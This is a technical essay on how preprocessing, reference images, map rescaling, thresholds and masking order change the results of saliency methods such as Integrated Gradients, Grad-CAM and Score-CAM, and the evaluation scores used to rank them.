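In an ImageNet-normalised input, black has a different value in each colour channel. Captum's *Layer Attribution*, a documentation page for an explanation library, lists a single number as an accepted form of the reference, but a single number can't represent black here. Using the red value of −2.12 for every channel, for example, would put blue about 18 levels below black on the 0–255 scale. It's safer to make a black image on that scale and preprocess it in the same way as the photographs.

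A "black" reference can be filled with the lowest value in either the dataset or the current image. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) uses the image's lowest value, which could be mid-grey in a foggy photograph.

### Relevance propagation and PatternAttribution

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network, and each input of a unit gets a share in proportion to its weight times its value. Kindermans and colleagues treat LRP as a case of deep Taylor decomposition, a family of methods whose shares are in proportion to

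w_i · (x_i − r_i)

with r set to 0. LRP therefore has the same fixed reference as Integrated Gradients with a zero vector, and fails for the same reason. In the two-pixel example, it divides the output of 2.1 into 2.36 for a and −0.26 for b when pixels run from 0 to 1. After the shift of −1, the shares are −0.7 and 2.8.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) cites a proof that a common version of LRP is identical to gradient times input when the network uses ReLU units (which replace negative values with 0), the reference is zero and there are no biases. A shift generally gives the first layer biases even if it had none before, so an identity that holds in one encoding may not hold in another.

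PatternAttribution passes the constant-shift test because it derives its reference from the covariance between inputs and outputs in the training data, and adding a constant to every image does not change covariances. Unlike the other methods, however, it needs access to the training data.

### SmoothGrad and the size of its noise

SmoothGrad makes N noisy copies of an image, computes a map for each and averages them:

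(1/N) · Σ g(x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here g is the underlying method. A shift moves every noisy copy by the same m, so SmoothGrad gives the same map in both encodings if g does, and generally a different one if g doesn't. Kindermans and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's map stayed the same when g was the plain gradient but changed when g was gradient times input.

Rescaling causes a separate problem, because σ is in the units of the encoding. Noise with σ = 1 on an ImageNet-normalised image has a standard deviation of 0.229 × 255, or about 58 grey levels, in the red channel and about 57 in the other two. The same σ is only one grey level on a 0–255 image, which is invisible, but it equals the full range of a 0–1 image and obscures the content. With noise of 58 levels, a red value of 204 would exceed 255 in about a fifth of the copies, so whether the code clips the noisy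 images is another setting.

Kindermans and colleagues print the formula without a value for σ. A value would be ambiguous without the encoding, since a σ of 0.15 is about 9 grey levels after ImageNet normalisation and 38 before it. Defining σ as a percentage of the image's own range mostly solves this. For a photograph that contains full black and full white, 10% of the range is 25.5 levels in the 0–1 encoding and about 28 in the red channel after normalisation. The two figures differ because the three colour channels have different limits after normalisation.

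### Normalisation as a remedy

Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data to cancel the shift before computing maps. If each pipeline subtracts its own dataset mean, then (x + m) − (mean + m) = x − mean, and both pipelines produce the same array. In the two-pixel example, gradient times input then gives (0.83, 0.285) for both encodings.

They acknowledge that the remedy has limits. Subtracting one mean per colour channel can't cancel a shift that varies from pixel to pixel, such as an added checkerboard or image of a cat. That would take a separate mean for every pixel. Ready-made ImageNet constants don't cancel any shift already applied to the images. Normalisation also makes everyone use the same convention, but that doesn't make the convention right, since mean grey now represents the absence of information.

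Quantus, a library of metrics for explanations, includes a test for input invariance. By default, it shifts the input by −1, adjusts the model's bias to compensate, and reports whether the maps stayed the same. It supports only constant shifts, so Integrated Gradients with a black reference can pass the test and still fail under a checkerboard shift. Zero padding can make the original and adjusted models give different outputs, so users should check that the outputs are equal before trusting the result.

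### Objections to input invariance

Tan considers the MNIST comparison unfair to the zero reference because the black reference shifts with the images and the zero reference does not. When Tan shifted the zero reference by the same offset, the
original map returned. I think Tan is right about the formula, and the algebra above shows why the map had to return.

The objection therefore applies to the convention of using zeros, not to Integrated Gradients itself. Kindermans and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, though they had already written in their paper that the method's success depends on the choice of reference. The practical warning also still applies, since Sarpong and Commey note that many gradient implementations use an all-zeros reference, which doesn't change when the encoding does.

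Tan also claims that no reference can restore the map after a shift that varies across the image, because the shifted model is effectively a new one. This contradicts the algebra, which holds for any fixed image m. His argument rests on a curve showing how uncertain the network is about uniform images at each brightness. The curve does look different after a cross-shaped shift, but it is irrelevant because Integrated Gradients no longer runs through uniform images after that shift. His attempt to recover the map may have failed simply because a convolutional layer has one bias per filter for the whole image, which can't cancel a shift that differs from place to place.

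Srinivas and Fleuret raise a more theoretical objection. They prove that a saliency map can't in general have two desirable properties at once, completeness and weak dependence. Completeness means that the map accounts for the network's output. Weak dependence means that the map stays the same wherever the network behaves as the same linear function. The basic reason is that a linear function of D inputs has D weights and a bias, so it has D + 1 parameters, while the map has only D numbers.

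They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x1 + 3x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x1 + x2 when both are above 1. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The input with the larger attribution changes from x2 to x1, although the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2 at all three points.

Srinivas and Fleuret describe input invariance as a stronger form of weak dependence and suggest that failures like those on MNIST may be unavoidable. This is too strong for recoding, because Integrated Gradients with a reference that moves with the images is complete relative to that reference and also passes the invariance test for every constant shift. Completeness and invariance to these shifts are therefore compatible.

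Their own method, FullGrad, attributes part of the output to the biases, including those hidden in normalisation layers, which they found are often much larger than the explicit ones. The parts then add up to the whole output. In the two-pixel example, the pixels get 1.8 and −0.2 and the bias gets 0.5, but shifting the input by −1 changes these to −0.2, 0.8 and 1.5. FullGrad's map includes gradient times input as one of its terms, so a shift can change the map too.

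Passing the input invariance test is also weak evidence that a saliency method is reliable. An edge detector passes without using the network, because adding a constant to an image doesn't change the differences between neighbouring pixels. Guided Backprop passes too, yet *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that it partly just recovers the input image. These examples are consistent with Kindermans and colleagues' claim that input invariance is a prerequisite for reliable attribution. But a benchmark shouldn't award points for invariance as though it measured quality.

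Another well-known requirement, implementation invariance, is that networks that give equal outputs on every input must have equal maps. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) lists it among the advantages of Integrated Gradients. This requirement doesn't settle the dispute because it doesn't apply to the two MNIST networks, which give different outputs for the same array of numbers and agree only when each gets the image in its own encoding.

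Later work has mostly extended the idea of invariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, consider networks whose predictions stay the same when, for example, the signal moves sideways. A saliency map should then move sideways with it. They replace the pass-or-fail verdict with the average cosine similarity between the expected and actual maps. In the two-pixel example, the similarity to the 0–1 map is 0.90 for the normalised map and −0.35 for the shifted one, a difference that is lost when both are recorded as failures. Their guarantee for methods with a reference requires that the transformation leave the reference unchanged. A uniform grey image meets this condition for sideways movement, but one with a dark left half doesn't.

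*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) examines the parallel case of a network whose parameters change while its function stays the same. It judges gradients by a decision that depends on them, partly because earlier research on attention weights had shown that the verdict on an explanation depends on its purpose. In a saliency benchmark, the decision is which method ranks higher, so a recoding that changed every map but not the ranking would do the benchmark little harm.

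### Which references move with the encoding

There are many alternatives to black and zero, and the algebra shows which of them follow a shift.

| Reference | Follows a uniform shift | Follows a checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | no | no |
| Lowest pixel value everywhere | yes | no |
| Black image sent through the same pipeline | yes | yes |
| Blurred copy of the image | yes | no |
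| Mean colour of the dataset | yes | no |
| Training images, or their pixel-by-pixel average | yes | yes |

Blurring fails on the checkerboard because it smooths the added pattern away, so the reference no longer contains the same m as the image.

The choice of reference has a large effect on scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three versions of Integrated Gradients with three references on 500 ImageNet images and a ResNet-18. It used the DiffID score, which is Insertion minus Deletion, so higher is better.

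| Method | Zero | Mean | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Ordinary Integrated Gradients nearly doubles its score when the baseline is a blurred image instead of zero, and moves from last to second place. The spectral method scores highest with zero and blur, and the guided method scores highest with the mean. The guided method's lead of 0.007 is small for 500 images, but the ordinary method's gain is much larger. Zero after ImageNet normalisation would be the ImageNet mean colour, so the difference between the zero and mean columns implies that either "zero" meant black or "mean" meant the average colour of each photograph.

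Tan proposes a maximum-entropy reference, the image for which the network's predicted probabilities are as evenly spread as possible, which he finds by gradient ascent. Because this reference is defined by the network's output, it shifts with any recoding of the input, provided that the search starts from the corresponding image. On a fully connected MNIST network, it scored 0.321 on average, against 0.272 for zero and 0.250 for black. Zero and black differ there because Tan had rescaled the pixels to run from −0.42 to 2.82, which puts zero 13% of the way from black to white.

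The advantage didn't carry over to Tan's other networks. On a convolutional MNIST network, the maximum-entropy image scored 0.511 and a reference of zero scored 0.531, although restricting the maximum-entropy image to one uniform value raised its score to 0.542. On a ResNet-18 for small colour photographs, Gaussian noise scored slightly higher than the maximum-entropy image, at 0.451 against 0.445. His test also replaces removed pixels with values from the maximum-entropy image, which could favour a method that uses the same image as its reference.

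*FRInGe* (2026) describes another approach, Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many references drawn from a distribution, usually the training data. It also cites a particle-physics study in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful results than a zero reference. *FRInGe* itself, like Tan, defines the starting point through the network's predictions instead of choosing an image by hand.

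Outside ordinary photographs, even the mean can be a poor reference. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), a study of tissue slides, found that the dataset mean often favours the more common class and that a zero vector may carry an unintended meaning for the network. To explain tumour slides, it instead uses patches from tumour-free slides as the reference. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that the mean state of a weather-like system may never occur, so the network has not been trained on it. Depending on the research question, a better reference could be the average for that day of the year or another forecast.

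## Computing class activation maps and turning them into comparable heatmaps

Grad-CAM needs no reference image, because it works with the feature maps of a convolutional layer and does not multiply anything by the input. This protects it from the effects of recoding, but its output is a coarse grid of numbers in arbitrary units. An evaluator has to enlarge the grid, rescale its values and often apply a threshold before comparing it with another map, and these steps can also change the scores.

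### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the map for a chosen class as follows:

1. Run the image through the network. Keep the feature maps A_k of the chosen layer and the class score y before softmax, the final step that turns raw scores (logits) into probabilities.
2. Backpropagate from y to the feature maps, which gives one derivative for every cell of every map.
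3. Average the derivatives over the Z cells of each feature map to get its weight: α_k = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and replace negative values with 0: L = ReLU(Σ α_k · A_k)
5. Enlarge L to the size of the image with bilinear interpolation.

Suppose a layer has two feature maps on a 2 × 2 grid, with values (4, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 3, 0) and weights 0.5 and −1. Their weighted sum is (2, 0.5, −3, 0), and step 4 replaces the negative value with zero, giving (2, 0.5, 0, 0). Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because they probably belong to other classes. Maps that kept them sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less accurately.

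In a later version of the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM matches the original CAM, up to a constant factor, on networks where CAM works. The factor is 1/Z, where Z is the number of positions in the feature map, so on a 7 × 7 grid the raw Grad-CAM values are 49 times smaller than the CAM values. Dividing each map by its own maximum removes the difference.

Not everyone defines step 1 in the same way. *Score-CAM* describes Grad-CAM as using the gradient of the class probability, which is

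p_c · (∂y_c/∂A − Σ_j p_j · ∂y_j/∂A)

Computing Grad-CAM from the softmax probability instead of the logit subtracts the average evidence for all classes, weighted by their probabilities, from the evidence for the chosen class. If a network splits most of its probability between two breeds of dog, features that count equally towards both would largely cancel out. Two teams that both report Grad-CAM scores could therefore have computed different maps.

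*Score-CAM* also claims in a footnote that the original method rescales the weights to add up to 1. The formula above has no such step. Rescaling would be harmless if the weights had a positive sum, but a negative sum would reverse the sign of every cell. In the example, the weights would become −1 and 2, and the weighted sum would become (−4, −1, 6, 0), so the map would highlight only the cell that counted against the class.

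### Recoding and mismatch

An exact recoding that shifts or rescales the input does not change the Grad-CAM map, because the feature maps and the derivatives in step 2 stay the same. This conclusion comes from the formulas, not from an experiment. Kindermans and colleagues could not have tested it on their MNIST network, which had no feature maps to build a Grad-CAM map from.

Grad-CAM can therefore test whether a recoding is exact. If two supposedly equivalent pipelines give maps that differ by more than rounding error, the recoding isn't exact, perhaps because of zero padding at the image border. The test doesn't work for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map. The Guided Backprop map consists of modified gradients with respect to the input, so its magnitude changes with the scale of the input.

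A preprocessing mismatch changes both the feature maps and their gradients. If an evaluator uses 0.5 for the mean and standard deviation instead of the ImageNet constants, each red value that enters the network is 0.458 times the correct value, minus 0.03. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking the input by a constant factor would shrink every feature map equally and leave the gradients unchanged, so the rescaled heatmap would look the same. Real classifiers have biases, which don't shrink with the input. Some units therefore switch between active and inactive, and the shape of the map can change by an amount we can't calculate from this algebra alone.

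### How the input size sets the grid

ResNet-50 produces a 7 × 7 grid from a 224-pixel image because it halves the resolution five times before its last feature maps. A 448-pixel image gives a 14 × 14 grid. Each cell still corresponds to a step of 32 pixels, so the map is finer relative to the object only because the object takes up more pixels. Enlarging the input can also create a mismatch with training if the network learned from smaller images.

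At this scale, the crop affects how an object lines up with the cells. An object 64 pixels wide may cover exactly two cells, but if the crop shifts by 16 pixels, it covers one cell and half of each neighbour.

Selvaraju and colleagues note that the last convolutional layer in VGG networks has a 14 × 14 grid. A pooling layer then reduces it to 7 × 7, so "the last layer" in a paper could mean either grid. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps got progressively worse further back, where layers respond to small local features less connected to the class.

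When enlarging a map bilinearly, some software places the centre of the first cell 16 pixels in from the edge of the image, and some places it on the first pixel. Outer highlights from the same 7 × 7 map can therefore appear about 16 pixels apart in two programs, which is enough to move the highest pixel out of a small object's box.

### Score-CAM

In *Score-CAM*, each feature map, enlarged to the size of the image and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, becomes a mask H_k. The algorithm multiplies the image x by each mask and computes

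S_k = f(x · H_k) − f(x_b)

α_k = exp(S_k) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

where f is the class score and x_b is a reference image. It then forms the weighted sum of the feature maps as in Grad-CAM. VGG16 has 512 feature maps in its last convolutional layer, so one heatmap takes 512 masked runs.

The multiplication makes the weights depend on preprocessing. A masked area fades to black if the code multiplies before input normalisation, and to the mean colour if it multiplies afterwards. The network's output may well differ between the two images. The paper lists its resizing, scaling and normalisation steps but doesn't state when the masking happens relative to them.

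Score-CAM also fails the input invariance test that Grad-CAM passes. Rescaling the input makes no difference, because the mask and the scale factor multiply, but shifting it changes the masked images. The masks H_k stay the same because they come from the feature maps, but their effect depends on the encoding. With pixels from 0 to 1, a mask value of 0.5 turns white into mid-grey and leaves black unchanged, whereas with pixels from −1 to 0 it turns black into mid-grey and leaves white unchanged. Blending the image with a fixed picture r, as x · H_k + r · (1 − H_k), would solve this if r used the same encoding as the image.

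### Softmax, logits and the zero reference

*Score-CAM* recommends computing the weights from softmax outputs rather than raw logits. Its evidence is one photograph of a dog and a cat, for which the "tiger cat" map highlighted both animals with logits but only the cat with softmax. A single photograph isn't enough to establish how often the choice makes this difference.

The paper is also unclear about which softmax it uses. Its discussion of this example refers to the network's output, where softmax runs over the classes, but the printed algorithm takes logits from the network and applies softmax over the feature maps, as in the formula above. With logits, a mask that scores 5 higher than another gets 148 times the weight. If the same formula is applied to class probabilities, the ratio can't exceed about 2.7, because probabilities differ by at most 1. The map would then be close to a plain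 average of all the feature maps and would hardly depend on the class.

Another consequence of the printed algorithm is that the reference image has no effect. Subtracting the same f(x_b) from every S_k multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels.

Subtracting the reference score f(x_b) does change the map in SS-CAM, the smoothed version of Score-CAM by Wang and colleagues. As printed, its weights are averages of the score differences with no softmax, so the subtraction lowers every weight by the same amount. Wang and colleagues set the reference "to 0" for simplicity, right after describing the ImageNet normalisation. If the zeros go directly into the network, the reference is a uniform image in the mean colour, but if they are normalised first, it is black. The choice probably matters little if f is a probability, since a uniform image rarely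 gets a high probability for any particular class, but it could matter considerably if f is a logit.

One of SS-CAM's two versions adds noise with σ = 2 to the masked image. On a normalised image, that is about 117 grey levels in the red channel, nearly half the full range. The other version adds the noise to the feature maps, so the size of the noise doesn't depend on how the image is encoded.

### Rescaling the finished map

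Everything described so far affects the map through the network. Map normalisation comes later and changes neither the input nor the network. The table applies five normalisation rules to the earlier example, (2, 0.5, −3, 0), before negative values are removed, with F standing for the map.

| Rule | Formula | Result | Cells above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (F − min) / (max − min) | 1, 0.7, 0, 0.6 | 3 |
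| Division by the maximum | F / max | 1, 0.25, −1.5, 0 | 1 |
| PaS, 90th percentile | (F − min) / 90th percentile of (F − min) | 1.10, 0.77, 0, 0.66 | 3 |
| IVR, 50th percentile | (F − P) / max(F − P), with P the 50th percentile of F | 1, 0.14, −1.86, −0.14 | 1 |
| Tanh | (e^F − e^−F) / (e^F + e^−F) | 0.96, 0.46, −1.00, 0 | 1 |

PaS ("percentile as a standard for thresholding") keeps a few extreme peaks from dominating the scale. IVR ("inferior value removal") does something similar at the bottom of the range.

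If a map has gone through step 4 of Grad-CAM and contains at least one 0, min-max scaling and division by the maximum give the same result. They can give different results for Score-CAM maps, because softmax weights are always positive. If the feature maps have no negative values, neither does their weighted sum, and its lowest cell is often above 0. Min-max scaling then removes a background that division by the maximum keeps.

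None of the rules in the table changes the ranking of the cells, so Deletion and Insertion scores stay the same unless the code creates ties by clipping values to between 0 and 1. Scores that depend on the cells' values can change a lot. For example, suppose an object's box covers a quarter of the image, and the map is 0.8 inside the box and 0.4 outside. The box contains 40% of the map's total weight. After min-max scaling, the map is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, so the box contains 100%.

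### Tanh inside Score-CAM

In *Reliable or Deceptive?*, Mitra, Sukul and colleagues (2024) use tanh in two places in a method they call ScoreCAM++. Tanh replaces min-max scaling in the masks, which changes the images that go into the network. It also rescales the feature maps in the final sum, which changes only the map. They tested the two changes separately on VGG-19.

| Version | Average Drop | Average Increase |
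|---|---|---|
| Tanh in the masks only | 9.76% | 28.07% |
| Tanh in both places | 4.28% | 43.13% |

A lower Average Drop is better. In their main results, Mitra and colleagues report 12.75% for ordinary Score-CAM on the same network, so the masks seem to account for about 3 points of the improvement and the final sum for more than 5. But they also report 7.28% for the full ScoreCAM++ in the main results, against 4.28% here. They don't explain this 3-point gap, which is as large as the apparent effect of the masks.

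For positive values, tanh reduces the contrast between important and unimportant regions relative to the peak, although they argue that it sharpens it. Activations of 1 and 3 become 0.76 and 0.995, so the weaker one rises from a third of the peak to about three-quarters. A flatter map used as a mask leaves more of the photograph visible, which tends to lower Average Drop. A map of all ones would leave the photograph unchanged and get a perfect score of 0%.

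Mitra and colleagues reply to a similar worry by pointing out that Augmented Grad-CAM++ highlights larger areas than their method but scores worse. This shows that area alone doesn't determine the score. A more direct test would be to apply tanh to the finished maps of every method and see whether ScoreCAM++ still scores best.

### How the rescaling rule changes a ranking

*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, by Kim, Choe and colleagues, is the most thorough study of map normalisation. Weakly supervised object localization means drawing a box around an object using a network trained only on class labels. Kim and colleagues compared plain CAM with five techniques that change how the network is trained, to make its map cover the whole object instead of the most distinctive part. For example, Hide-and-Seek (HaS) hides random patches of the training images, and CutMix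 pastes patches from one image into another.

They combined these six methods with three networks, three datasets and four rescaling rules. The table gives the results on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, averaged over VGG16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50. Each figure is the percentage of correct boxes, averaged over three overlap thresholds (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7).

| Method | Min-max | Maximum | PaS | IVR |
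|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 61.13 | 62.37 | 60.23 | 64.29 |
| HaS | 60.58 | 65.37 | 58.09 | 67.85 |
| ACoL | 59.99 | 59.68 | 59.90 | 61.78 |
| SPG | 57.52 | 59.24 | 56.17 | 61.73 |
| ADL | 61.14 | 63.40 | 59.65 | 63.94 |
| CutMix | 60.83 | 64.14 | 59.90 | 66.80 |

The columns differ only in the rescaling rule. HaS ranks fourth with min-max, fifth with PaS and first with the other two rules. An earlier benchmark used min-max throughout and concluded that methods had hardly improved since CAM. The first column supports that conclusion, because the best method there beats CAM by only 0.01 points. In the last column, HaS beats CAM by 3.56 points.

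The result arises because one threshold has to work for every image in the dataset. A poor threshold can't explain it, since the evaluation already used the best one for each method. For a single image, min-max and division by the maximum can produce exactly the same regions at suitable thresholds. But under min-max, a few very negative cells in one map push up all its other values, as the −3 did in the small example, and at the shared threshold the box covers nearly the whole picture. In one of the bird experiments, almost every image with a raw value below −0.07 failed under min-max.

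The effect of the normalization rule depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, ADL ranks fifth with min-max and first with IVR, though it leads by only 0.08 points. On OpenImages, where the score compares pixels with the object's outline, CAM ranks first under all four rules and scores highest with division by the maximum.

Kim and colleagues proposed IVR themselves, and its advantage is a little smaller than they suggest. It did not improve on min-max in five of the 54 combinations of method, network and dataset, although the abstract reports gains in every case. They also tuned IVR's percentile on validation images with known boxes, choosing values from 5 to 60, but kept PaS's at 90.

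In *Supplementary material for Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Kim and colleagues repeat the comparison after setting all negative classification weights to 0. This removes the main source of negative cells, and IVR's advantage over min-max for CAM on the bird images falls from 3.16 points to 0.60. HaS now beats CAM by 3.66 points even with min-max. The best rule for CAM now differs by dataset: PaS on ImageNet, IVR on the bird images and min-max on OpenImages.

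These experiments compared training techniques using the same method of computing the map. Grad-CAM normally sets negative values to zero, so the gap between min-max normalization and division by the maximum should mostly disappear for its maps. We therefore can't use these numbers to predict how much a ranking of Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Integrated Gradients would change.

### Thresholds in localisation scores

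Many localisation scores turn the heatmap into a region by keeping everything above a threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues kept values above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) tested how much the threshold affects a ranking of saliency methods. Aksoy applied seven methods to a ResNet-18 that separates melanoma from other lesions, using 500 photographs of skin lesions. Aksoy then rescaled each map to 0 to 1 and measured the intersection over union between the region above the threshold and the outlined lesion.

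| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

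LIME, which hides patches of the image and fits a simple model to the network's outputs, moves from fourth place to second and then first as the threshold rises, because the other methods' scores fall below its score. LIME's score stays the same, which suggests that its maps had practically only two values. XRAI, which sums Integrated Gradients over regions of the image, leads at the two lower thresholds.

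Plain Integrated Gradients comes last at all three thresholds, but its score varies widely. Aksoy's summary score for the method, an area under the curve across many thresholds, is 33% below its score at 0.3 and 203% above its score at 0.7. The abstract's claim that the threshold can alter rankings "by over 200 percentage points" comes from these differences in score, which are not changes in rank.

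Aksoy's remedy is to compute the overlap at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve. XRAI then scores highest at 0.184, followed by LIME at 0.141. The area is smaller than the average overlap because the thresholds span only 0.9. That is why LIME's result is 10% below its constant score of 0.157, a difference the paper reports as statistically significant. The shortfall is the same for every method and doesn't affect the ranking.

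Aksoy calls this evaluation threshold-free, but it still depends on how the maps are normalised. Taking the square root of every value in a 0–1 map keeps the pixels in the same order but raises most of their values, so more pixels pass each threshold and the area changes. The square root would not affect Kim and colleagues' approach, which finds the best threshold for each method but needs labelled images to do so.

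Grad-CAM's low ranking in this study may also partly reflect the choice of layer. Aksoy took its feature maps from the third of ResNet-18's four main stages, which has a 14 × 14 grid at this input size. That stage kept its ImageNet weights, since training adapted only the fourth stage and the classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues found worse maps at earlier layers, so Grad-CAM might have scored higher with the last stage, the usual choice, despite its coarser grid.

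A simpler method is to keep a fixed share of each map, such as the highest 20% of pixels, so that any rescaling that preserves the order of the pixels produces the same region. The evaluator still has to choose the share, and maps with only two values, like those from LIME, need a rule for breaking ties.

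## Masking the image before or after normalisation

Average Drop and related metrics need no threshold because the evaluator uses the whole map as a mask. The evaluator can apply the mask before or after normalising the input, and papers often don't report the order.

### Three scores from one masked image

Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, introduced Average Drop and Average Increase to compare their method with Grad-CAM. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, later added Average Gain. Let Y be the network's confidence in a class on the full image and O its confidence on the masked one. For N images,

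Average Drop = (100 / N) · Σ max(0, Y − O) / Y

Average Increase = (100 / N) · (number of images with O > Y)

Average Gain = (100 / N) · Σ max(0, O − Y) / (1 − Y)

Three images are enough to show how they work.

| Image | Y | O | Drop | Increase | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50% | no | 0% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0% | yes | 25% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 10% | no | 0% |
| Score | | | 20% | 33.3% | 8.3% |

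A low Average Drop is good, as are a high Average Gain and a high Average Increase. Average Drop is relative to the starting confidence, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as the fall in image 1. *JAFAR* (2025), a paper on enlarging feature maps, explains that Average Gain divides the rise in confidence by the room for improvement. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 is therefore a gain of 50%. Average Increase counts every rise equally, even one of 0.0001.

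The scores can rank the same maps differently. On the Pascal VOC photographs, Chattopadhay and colleagues found that Grad-CAM++ had a better (lower) Average Drop than Grad-CAM, 19.53% against 28.54%, but Grad-CAM had a better (higher) Average Increase, 21.43% against 18.96%. They still present the results as support for Grad-CAM++.

Papers also run different tests under the same name. *Score-CAM* changes the mask to mute half the pixels. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), a study of face recognition, and *Multi-Head Explainer* (2025) remove the important regions instead of keeping them, so in those papers a high Average Drop is good.

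In the original definition of Average Drop, Chattopadhay and colleagues multiply the image by the map, but they mention rescaling the map to the range 0 to 1 only as a modification for their localisation test. Taken literally, this means the maps in the Average Drop test were in arbitrary units. They probably rescaled those maps too, since a mask value of 5 would make most pixels brighter than white.

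### Fading to black or to grey

Let x be a pixel value between 0 and 1, and let k be the mask value at that position. If the code masks first, the pixel becomes kx, which fades towards black as k falls. If it normalises first, the network receives

k · (x − mean) / sd

An unmasked pixel with the value mean + k(x − mean) would have produced the same number. As k falls, this pixel fades towards the mean colour of the dataset. The gap between the two versions is

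mean + k(x − mean) − kx = (1 − k) · mean

For a red value of 0.8, a mask value of 0.25 and the ImageNet constants, the results are as follows.

| Order | Value entering the network | Equivalent red value, 0–1 | Equivalent red value, 0–255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 1.376 | 0.8 | 204 |
| Mask, then normalise | −1.245 | 0.2 | 51 |
| Normalise, then mask | 0.344 | 0.564 | 144 |

The gap does not depend on the standard deviation or on x. Bright and dark pixels shift by the same amount, so the two masked pictures differ by a smooth grey overlay that is strongest where the map is lowest. Where k is constant, both pictures keep the same share of the original contrast.

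Masking before normalisation creates different false edges from masking afterwards. Suppose the mask falls from 1 to 0 across a blank wall of brightness x. Masking first fades the wall to black, which adds a step of size x. Masking afterwards fades it to the mean grey, which adds a step of size |x − mean|. The first step is larger whenever x is more than half the mean, or about 62 on the 0–255 scale in the red channel. In a night photograph, the second step is larger. Masking afterwards fades the black sky to grey and puts a pale haze around the object, while masking first leaves the sky unchanged.

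Multiplying the network's input by the map fades the image to grey if the data pipeline normalises the images, but to black if the network normalises its own input. Two evaluators with the same predictions, maps and metric code could therefore get different Average Drops. Multiplicative masking fails the input invariance test here for the same reason that it does inside Score-CAM.

Blending towards a specified colour removes the ambiguity here, as it does for Score-CAM's masks. *Multi-Head Explainer* does this in a variant called Soft Average Drop, which fades the important regions towards μ, the mean intensity of the input. For a grey medical scan, normalisation changes μ in the same way as the pixel values, so masking before or after normalisation gives the same result.

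A clause in the text would be enough to specify whether the image is masked before or after normalisation. For example, *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) uses zeros after normalisation as its reference image and adds that, for ImageNet models, this corresponds to grey before normalisation.

### Which order did the papers use?

Jacob Gildenblat, who wrote the pytorch-grad-cam library, infers that Chattopadhay and colleagues masked the image before normalisation and that later papers masked it afterwards. The papers only partly support this inference. He also complains that researchers didn't share their evaluation code.

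In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhay and colleagues describe multiplying the map by the "original image", which sounds like the photograph before normalisation. But their equation calls this the input image, which could mean the image before or after normalisation. The file list of their released code includes a classification script, model definitions and helper files, but no file named for evaluation. This is consistent with the complaint that the evaluation code was not shared.

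The second half is harder to check because the later papers use similar notation.

- *Score-CAM* also speaks of masking the "original input". However, its printed algorithm passes the masked and unmasked images to the same function, with no step in between. If that function takes normalised images, the masking inside the method comes after normalisation. The evaluation may have worked in the same way, but the text doesn't settle it.
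- Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, set out to make such evaluations replicable. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images instead of a random sample, and they describe the crop and the normalisation. They write the masked image as the product of x and its map without specifying whether x is normalised.
- Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of formula on their poster for Opti-CAM, again without specifying which x they mean.
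- *Canonical Saliency Maps* appeared after both *Grad-CAM++* and *Score-CAM* and follows their procedure, apart from removing the important regions. It describes the mask as "darkening" them. That suggests fading to black and so counts against a general switch, although the word may just be loose.

At least one implementation is public. TorchCAM, a library of CAM methods, gives the code for Average Drop and Average Increase on its *Evaluation metrics* documentation page. The code multiplies the map by a tensor that the documentation describes as preprocessed for the model, so with the usual external normalisation it fades the image to grey. TorchCAM cites *Grad-CAM++* as the source of both metrics, so if Gildenblat is right about that paper, the library computes a different score under the same name. His complaint still applies to the code behind published tables, since TorchCAM's is a general-purpose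 implementation.

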